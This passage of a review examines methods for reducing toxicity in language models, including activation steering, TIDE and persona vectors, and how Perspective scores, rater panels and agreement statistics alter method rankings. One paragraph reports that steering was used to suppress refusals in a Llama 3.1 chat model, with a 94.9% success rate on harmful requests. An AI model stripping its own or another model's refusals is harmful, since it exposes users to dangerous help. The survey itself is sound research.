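The version with the lowest toxicity broke the model, with perplexity above 100 and MMLU accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers. Another version made the model slightly more toxic.

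Limiting side effects can also change which method performs best. Nguyen and colleagues compared steering methods on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, testing each method at one setting. Their own method, PID steering, uses a formula from industrial control systems. At each layer, it combines the current difference between the two averages with the sum of the differences at earlier layers and the change since the previous layer. On Gemma 2 2B, a classifier rated 0.51% of continuations as toxic with PID steering, compared with 4.17% without steering, 0.74% with ITI and 1.20% with CAA.

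But PID steering raised Gemma's perplexity by 9%, from 13.98 to 15.22, and lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.4% of its original value, so it would have failed both limits in the DSAS study. Sequential Mean-AcT (the method PID steering builds on) and ITI would have failed only the perplexity limit. The best result within the limits was 1.12%, from a simpler version of Mean-AcT that computes each layer's direction separately. PID steering might still give the best result at a lower strength, but results from a single setting can't show this.

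### A prompt against steering

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, compared steering directly with an instruction in the prompt. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and limited steering to a fixed share of tokens. Their first method, CFP, steers the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the desired behaviour. The second, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It steers each token with this probability, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

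p = p₀ + 1.0 × e + 0.2 × ē

Here e is how far the current token falls short of a target alignment, ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, and p₀ sets the overall share of steered tokens. If one token falls short by 0.3 after several that met the target, ē is 0.06 and the probability rises by 0.312. If the shortfall persists, ē approaches 0.3 and the increase approaches 0.36.

The choice of tokens made a large difference. When steering acted on half of Gemma's tokens, choosing them at random lowered the average toxicity score by 0.12, while CLABS lowered it by 0.24. Without its running average, CLABS lowered the score by 0.21. This 0.03 gap is only slightly larger than each result's standard deviation over three runs (0.02), so the benefit of the running average is less certain than that of choosing tokens by their alignment.

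The prompt was a long list of strict rules that forbade slurs, profanity and threats. Eshraghi and colleagues tried several versions and kept the one that gave the lowest toxicity while the text remained coherent. CFP and CLABS reduced toxicity more than this prompt did on inputs from RealToxicityPrompts, except when they could steer only a very small share of tokens.

A separate test measured the quality of answers to ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set, while the toxicity treatments were active. Two language models compared each answer with the untreated model's. The win rates in the table therefore measure helpfulness and fluency, not toxicity.

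| Gemma 2 2B with | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | – | 23.0 |
| Safety prompt | 42.4% | 46.3% | 23.5 |
| Steering on every token | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| Steering on a random half | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| CFP on half the tokens | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| CLABS on half the tokens | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |

Selective steering preserved quality better than the prompt or steering every token. It may also have improved the answers, but the test used only 200 instructions, so the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points if each instruction counts once.

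The result may be due more to this prompt than to prompting in general. A different prompt, meant to make the model express fear, left answer quality nearly unchanged, with win rates of 50.3% and 48.1%. The strict safety rules may therefore have caused much of the loss. Both models were also base versions without chat training, which follow instructions less reliably. In Wang, Li and colleagues' persona study, a description of an agreeable personality more than halved the toxicity scores of three recent chat models. Eshraghi and colleagues limited their conclusions to base models.

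### TIDE, a search without training

Steering directions and gates require labelled examples, but Saglam and Kalogerias's TIDE works without them. It changes the prompt's token embeddings before they enter the first layer. For each prompt, TIDE searches for a small change that makes the continuation less toxic.

The method can't calculate the best change directly, because the toxicity scorer, Perspective, returns only a score. It therefore tries random changes and estimates a direction from the results:

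g = average over i of [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ

X is the original representation of the prompt, Φ is the toxicity of the resulting continuation, Uᵢ is a random change and μ is its size. For example, suppose the original toxicity score is 0.8 and μ is 0.1. A change in direction (1, 0) raises the score to 0.9, and a change in direction (0, 1) lowers it to 0.7. The estimate is then (0.5, −0.5), so TIDE moves the representation in the opposite direction, (−1, 1). TIDE repeats this until the score falls below 0.5, and limits how far the representation can move from the original. The changes are so small that converting the final representation back into words always gave the original prompt.

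Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on GPT-2 Large using 1,199 especially provocative prompts, with three continuations per prompt. DeStein and Toxification Reversal are steering methods, while RAD is a guided-decoding method with adjustable strength.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
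| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 0.321 | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, strength 50 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

TIDE almost never left a reply above the threshold, but DeStein and the stronger version of RAD had lower expected maximum toxicity. This is because TIDE's stopping rule doesn't require it to reduce a score of 0.45 any further. At a perplexity of about 5.5, TIDE did better than RAD on both measures.

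Steering does not rank consistently against other methods. On toxicity, DeStein beat GeDi and DExperts, but Toxification Reversal did worse than GeDi.

TIDE requires no training but needs extra computation for every prompt. On Llama 3.1, each step of the search generates 17 continuations, and the whole search takes up to about 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD. The six baselines did not include rejection sampling with the same scorer and the same number of continuations, which would have been a natural comparison. At the main test's temperature of 0.1, rejection sampling would have gained little because the samples would have been nearly identical. At a temperature of 1, where TIDE also did well, rejection sampling would have been a much stronger baseline.

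### Persona vectors, during use or during training

Researchers working with Anthropic applied the same idea to character traits in 2025. They gave a chat model some system prompts that encouraged a trait and others that discouraged it, then averaged the activations over the replies to each kind of prompt. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector for that trait. The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and a tendency to make up facts.

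A developer can subtract the vector for an unwanted trait while the model writes. This reduced the trait, but strong steering also lowered MMLU accuracy. The researchers therefore also tried adding the vector during fine-tuning instead of subtracting it. The added vector already supplies the trait that the training data would otherwise teach, so training changes the weights less in that direction. After training, the developer removes the vector. This limited the growth of the trait with less damage to MMLU accuracy than steering during use.

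Persona vectors could help reduce toxic replies that contain no toxic words, such as those that agree with a user's insults. A sycophancy vector represents agreement with the user, while a direction based on toxic and non-toxic sentences mainly captures abusive language. But the researchers measured general character traits and did not test whether the sycophancy vector reduces agreement with insults.

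### From continuations to conversations

Most steering tests still have a model continue a text. TET is closer to conversation because some of its prompts are requests, such as one for a hateful rap, but a reply succeeds if it avoids toxic language, whether or not it disagrees with the user. A user's insult could trigger a gate even when the reply sounds polite, because the activations for the reply also depend on the earlier messages. The gate would then push the reply towards non-toxic language, but a reply such as "I completely agree" is already non-toxic, even though it endorses the insult.

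*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called AUSteer on chat models. AUSteer changes at most 100 of a model's internal activation values, chosen because they consistently differ between good and bad examples. On difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, it achieved a detoxification score of 89.7% on Llama 2 Chat, compared with 84.6% for CAA. On Gemma 2's chat version, every steering method scored between 98.8% and 99.3%. The published results include no scores for the models without steering, so they don't show how much of this safety came from steering rather than the models' earlier training.

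Feng and colleagues also asked three people to rate replies from 1 to 5. AUSteer scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than SADI, an earlier steering method, on both text quality and how well the replies met the goal. The ratings included a second task unrelated to toxicity.

Anyone who can steer an open chat model towards safe behaviour can also use steering to make it less safe. Nguyen and colleagues used steering to suppress refusals in the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1, and their attack succeeded on 94.9% of harmful requests.

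### The missing comparison with fine-tuning

The main comparisons by Ferrando de las Morenas, Nguyen, Eshraghi, Feng, Saglam and their respective colleagues all lack a fine-tuning baseline. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that steering is meant for cases with too little data for fine-tuning. That may be true of unusual behaviours, but toxicity data is plentiful, as shown by the large comment collections used to train DExperts.

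In Shao and colleagues' comparison, LM-Steer, which resembles steering, did not beat either fine-tuning method on any of the four models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* compared steering with training more directly. On GPT-2, subtracting a toxic direction from the activations reduced toxicity somewhat less than DPO did, at similar perplexity. Both studies used text continuation, so neither shows which approach would work better when a chatbot replies to a toxic user.

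## How classifiers and human raters change the ranking

Most comparisons of steering, guided decoding and fine-tuning rely on an automatic toxicity score, usually from the Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. When other researchers rescored some of the same texts or asked people to rate them, several rankings changed.

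### How Perspective scores a text

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw had people label online comments and trained a model to predict the labels. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the labelling instructions were looser than this definition, because rudeness alone was enough for a toxic label. Since the new version described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), a single model has processed text in many languages, character by character.

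The model returns a number between 0 and 1 that expresses its confidence that a text is toxic, rather than how toxic the text is. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out that a text scoring 0.7 is not necessarily worse than one scoring 0.5, and they describe the scores as calibrated probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that the scores are calibrated, because Jigsaw adjusted them on a data set that was half toxic, unlike almost any real collection of text.

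The difference matters when toxic text is rare. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of toxicity in the balanced data, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, a reply with the same score has odds of 4 × 2/98, or about 0.08, which is a probability of about 7.5%.

Perspective ignores the conversation because its input is a single short text, of which it scores only the first 501 characters.

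### The same texts, scored again in 2023

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023. The original scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

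Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that defined arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The score for a sentence with a respelled swearword rose from 0.21 to 0.91, perhaps because the newer model processes text character by character. The new scores are probably more accurate, but researchers can't compare them with the old ones.

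Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text from 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark less than six months old that had kept each model's original scores while adding new models. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, which altered the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. This small drop moved it 12 places because many models had similar scores. After rescoring, the models in 23rd and 32nd place were only 0.6 points apart. The ranks of the least toxic models hardly changed.

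The third test concerned detoxification methods. The baseline scores reported for comparison with UDDIA, a 2022 method that acts during generation, came from Liu and colleagues' 2021 study. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's published text, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. This 29% drop, with no change to the text, was larger than DAPT's effect in any of the earlier continuation studies.

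The baselines' scores fell too, but not all by the same proportion. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic than in its own paper and DAPT looked less toxic, as would be expected if UDDIA's text had originally been scored with a more lenient version of Perspective than the baselines' text. The shift towards DAPT also brings the results closer to Faal and colleagues' ranking, although DExperts still ranked ahead of DAPT when Cao and colleagues rescored both.

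Rescoring only the continuations also leaves the prompt labels out of date. Most researchers still use the 2020 labels to separate toxic from non-toxic prompts, but almost half of the prompts labeled toxic then would no longer count as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated the prompt labels as well, the models' measured toxicity on toxic prompts rose.

### After Perspective closes

Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to a replacement. After that, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new method or check an old result.

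Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. Researchers can use these scores to compare future classifiers with Perspective, but not to get Perspective scores for replies that models write in 2027.

The available replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and it scores swearing as toxic whatever the speaker's intention. OpenAI's moderation service has a model name that always points to the latest version, so its scores could also change without notice. Guard models such as Llama Guard take their definition of harm from a prompt, so two papers can use the same model and still measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues found no classifier with both a fixed, citable version and a clearly stated definition of what it measures.

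Older comparisons remain usable if their authors published the generated texts. Anyone can then score all the methods again with one downloadable classifier.

### False alarms after strong detoxification

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested whether very low toxicity scores still correspond to human judgments. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and tried three ways to reduce its toxicity. The first was to train on only the 22% of documents with the lowest Perspective scores. The second was rejection sampling, which generated up to four continuations and stopped when a separate classifier gave one a very low toxicity score. The third was PPLM, the guided-decoding method that had done best in Gehman and colleagues' study. The table gives toxicity probability over 25 continuations.

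| Treatment | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Filtered training text | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Filtered text and rejection sampling | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model. Welbl and colleagues included many continuations with high Perspective scores and weighted the results to correct for this. On average, the human ratings fell along with the automatic ones, so Perspective ranked the treatments in roughly the right order.

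The high scores were much less reliable. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic ones than the scores suggested, and the gap grew with stronger treatment. After the strongest treatments, most continuations that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false alarms. Some increase in the share of false alarms is unavoidable, because a treatment that removes toxic text leaves fewer correct high scores. Expected maximum toxicity is especially sensitive to these errors because it keeps only the highest of 25 scores.

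Many false alarms involved identity terms. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A small difference between two heavily treated models may therefore depend on how often each one mentions gay people. The usual 20-token limit also causes errors, because it can cut a harmless word down to an offensive fragment.

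Human ratings also changed the order of DAPT and BlenderBot on ToxiChat. Human raters can catch toxic replies that a filter's own classifier misses.

### Minority dialects and identity terms

A method that learns from a toxicity classifier, or from the labelled comments used to train it, can also learn to avoid harmless text about minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this with DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten samples. They applied all four to a medium-sized GPT-2, with the same labelled online comments as training data.

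"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English and on versions of the same tweets in what it calls White-Aligned English. A third set mentioned minority identities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the set that mentioned minority identities. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and this ratio rose to almost 400 as GeDi's strength increased.

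Crowdworkers then compared continuations from each treated model with those from untreated GPT-2, using 50 prompts in African-American English and 50 in White-Aligned English, with three workers per comparison. Every method reduced toxicity, but all except DAPT also made the text less fluent, and more than 80% of the workers found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt. The treated models did worse still on African-American English prompts, where workers preferred GeDi for relevance only half as often as on White-Aligned ones.

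GeDi had lower toxicity than DAPT in Liu and colleagues' study, and Krause and colleagues' raters scored its language slightly higher than GPT-2's. With prompts from Twitter, however, DAPT reduced quality less than GeDi did, which changes GeDi's position among the baselines. Part of the general loss in quality probably arises because the methods learned from comments rather than tweets, but that does not explain the extra loss on one dialect.

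Xu, Pathak and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so a model learns to associate both the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar side effect in their filtered models, which became worse at predicting text about women than text about men. They also found that the scorer can exaggerate differences in toxicity between dialects. After strong filtering, toxicity probability was 0.22 for prompts in African-American English and 0.14 for White-Aligned prompts. Human raters found no clear difference between the two groups, giving average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04.

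Average perplexity is a poor check for this kind of harm, especially with rejection sampling. If a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the logarithm of perplexity by at most:

−ln(ε)/n

Suppose a filter rejects nine in ten texts about women and accepts everything else. The perplexity of a 100-token text then rises by at most 2.3%, even though the system writes about women far less often.

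### DSTC10: one winner by preference, another order by safety

Human ratings avoid the classifier's errors, but their results depend on whether raters judge each reply alone or choose between two. Welbl and colleagues warn that pairwise tests can exaggerate small differences between two harmless texts.

The tenth Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC10) used both kinds of rating. Its safe-chatbot task was meant to be a shared evaluation of chatbots that teams would build to answer toxic comments politely. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) reports that no team entered, so the organisers tested three existing systems: a DialoGPT model fine-tuned on non-toxic replies to toxic comments, BlenderBot 2.0 with its safety layer, and GPT-3 with a prompt that described a friendly assistant.

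Seven annotators compared pairs of replies to 160 toxic comments. They also flagged any reply that was toxic or might encourage the user. On a smaller set of pairs, they compared the chatbots' replies with the original human replies.

| Source of reply | Preferred | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2.0 | 44.3% | 9.9% |
| GPT-3 | 27.3% | 14.9% |
| Fine-tuned DialoGPT | 17.9% | 13.8% |
| People | 44.3% | 7.8% |

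GPT-3 ranked second among the chatbots by preference, but its replies were flagged most often. The one-point gap in flags could easily be chance. Still, annotators clearly preferred GPT-3 to DialoGPT even though its replies were not flagged less often. Annotators had to choose the better answer, and a relevant reply can win even if it is slightly rude.

Annotators flagged 7.8% of the human replies, even though the organisers had selected those replies with a toxicity detector and a list of swearwords. A chatbot with a similar rate may be about as safe, by this measure, as the people in the data.

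### Votes and chance agreement

Most studies combine several ratings of each reply, and the rule for combining them can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical comparison, every reply from bot A offends 30% of people, while one in five replies from bot B offends everyone and the rest offend nobody. The table shows the share of each bot's replies that each rule would count as unsafe if the raters were a random sample of people.

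| Rule | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three raters | 66% | 20% |
| At least two of five | 47% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 20% |
| Majority of 104 | almost 0% | 20% |

If three raters each independently have a 30% chance of flagging a reply from bot A, a majority will flag 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%, of its replies. Baheti and colleagues used a two-of-five rule on ToxiChat, counting a reply as offensive if at least two of five raters flagged it. This rule makes mildly offensive systems look much worse than a majority rule would. With a very large panel, majority voting misses any reply that only a minority finds offensive.

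Papers usually report how well the raters agreed. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Suppose two raters each judge 100 replies from an untreated model and 100 from a detoxified one. In each set, each rater is the one who calls the reply toxic in half of their disagreements.

| Model | Both say unsafe | Both say safe | Disagree | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
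|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 10 | 70 | 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| Detoxified | 1 | 91 | 8 | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |

For the untreated model, each rater calls 20 replies unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.68, and kappa is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. For the detoxified model, each rater calls only five replies unsafe. They agree more often, but kappa falls by more than half because nearly all of that agreement could be chance. A low kappa in a study of very safe chatbots therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless.

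Agreement was poor when the DSTC10 annotators sorted 1,290 replies into three grades of suitability. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was only 0.1. Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to cultural differences between annotators in the United States, Europe and Asia. The instructions may also have contributed, since they gave no examples and defined the top grade partly by what a company's chatbot could say.

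### DICES: 104 raters for every conversation

A panel of three or five people is too small to show whether disagreement is random or follows social groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) therefore provides far more ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot. One part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations and 123 US raters, chosen to balance age and ethnic groups. Removing 19 of these raters for low-quality work left 104 ratings of each conversation.

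Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, political statements and other policy violations. A single "yes" counted as a judgement of "unsafe". Just over 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Not all the conversations were extreme. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces an example from the larger part in which the reply under review is "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

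Safety specialists at Google also labelled the 350 conversations, and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The specialists labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd had labelled them safe, and 4% the other way round, so their unsafe rate was 26 points higher for the same replies. In Xu and colleagues' BlenderBot test, some of the treated models differed from the untreated model by about that much.

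Some ethnic groups also agreed among themselves more than others, but the order of the groups depended on the statistic. White raters chose the same answer as one another most often, and multiracial raters least often. On a measure of inter-rater reliability, Latino raters agreed most, possibly because reliability measures usually correct for chance, as kappa does. With that correction, a group that gives the same answer to most conversations scores lower for the same rate of agreement.

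DICES has enough ratings for researchers to simulate many panels of three or five raters and see how much the result changes. However, it measures a broader kind of safety than toxicity, and Aroyo and colleagues could not fully separate sincere disagreement from rater error.

### SafetyKit: one set of replies, three tools

SafetyKit was a more practical attempt at shared evaluation. Dinan and colleagues released quick automatic tests that work on any chatbot and software for collecting human ratings. They chose not to combine the results into one score because researchers might then tune their chatbots to raise it.

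The tests for offensive replies use 180 messages in each of four settings: polite conversation, Twitter posts, openly unsafe messages, and the provocations from BAD. A word list, a safety classifier and Perspective check every reply. The table shows the share of replies that two of these tools flagged in the BAD setting.

| Chatbot | Perspective | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 1.1% | 18.3% |
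| Kuki | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | 8.3% | 22.2% |
| BlenderBot, 90 million parameters | 10.6% | 17.8% |
| GPT-2 | 13.3% | 35.6% |

DialoGPT is the safest of the five according to Perspective but only third according to the classifier, which ranks Kuki first. Both tools rank GPT-2 last. DialoGPT's 1.1% on Perspective is only two replies, so chance may explain its narrow lead over Kuki, but not the large difference between its Perspective and classifier scores.

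Dinan and colleagues checked the tools on 500 human-labelled messages from BAD. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the tool flagged.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 94% | 7% |
| Perspective | 82% | 35% |
| Safety classifier | 70% | 49% |

Each tool missed at least half of the unsafe messages. If a tool's precision and recall were the same for every chatbot, its errors would change the measured rates of unsafe messages but not the chatbots' ranking. The conflicting rankings suggest that the tools miss a larger share of unsafe messages from some chatbots than from others.

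Agreement with a hateful statement was even harder to measure. Three of the researchers labelled 75 replies, and a classifier that took the whole exchange as input correlated best with their majority vote, at 0.61. The correlation was 0.30 for a stance classifier, 0.22 for positive sentiment, and −0.09 for a negation test. The weak result for sentiment is another reason to doubt the harmful-agreement test in Sheng and colleagues' persona study.

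### Language models as toxicity judges

A language model used as a judge can be given the conversation as well as the reply, which should help it detect replies that agree with an insult. The available comparisons from 2025 test these judges mainly on a simpler task, rewriting a toxic sentence politely.

*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system whose rank in a multilingual contest changed with the scoring method. It came first in several languages under the original automatic scoring. The organisers then rescored all the entries with a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on human preferences from the previous year's contest, and the system fell to third place in both groups of languages. Training on human preferences does not by itself establish that the second ranking was better.

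Checking that requires new human ratings. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compares word-based measures, neural scorers and language-model judges with human ratings in nine languages. It tests its fine-tuned judges on text from systems absent from their training data. Otherwise, a judge could do well by recognising the style of familiar systems and then fail on a new method.

The instructions given to a language-model judge also affect what it measures. Lu and Lam's prompt, for example, made GPT-4 count friendly swearing as toxic. In 2026, Hartmann and colleagues recommended that researchers publish the prompt and settings of any such judge. They preferred human labels where possible, and otherwise a calibrated classifier with downloadable weights.

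### What two papers would have to report

For an automatic score, a reader needs the exact threshold and the scorer's exact version, or the date of scoring if it has no version number. Gehman and colleagues' paper counts a score of 0.5 as toxic, but their code counts only scores above 0.5. HELM uses Perspective's score for the first section of a text, while most other studies use the score for the whole text. HELM also counts identical toxic continuations only once. Two papers can therefore report the same measure for the same model and get different numbers.

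Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and score it again whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model too.

Papers that use human raters should report the exact question asked, the number and background of the raters, and the rule for combining their votes. Publishing each rater's answers is even more useful, because other researchers can then apply a different rule or calculate agreement within groups of raters. Kappa should appear beside the raw agreement and the share of replies rated unsafe, since it depends on both.

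The most valuable thing to publish is the full set of replies, with the prompts that produced them. Pozzobon and colleagues could correct the older comparisons only because other researchers had released their generated texts or agreed to share them. With the texts, later researchers can replace a scorer that has changed or closed and ask new raters about failures the original study did not measure, such as agreement with a toxic user.
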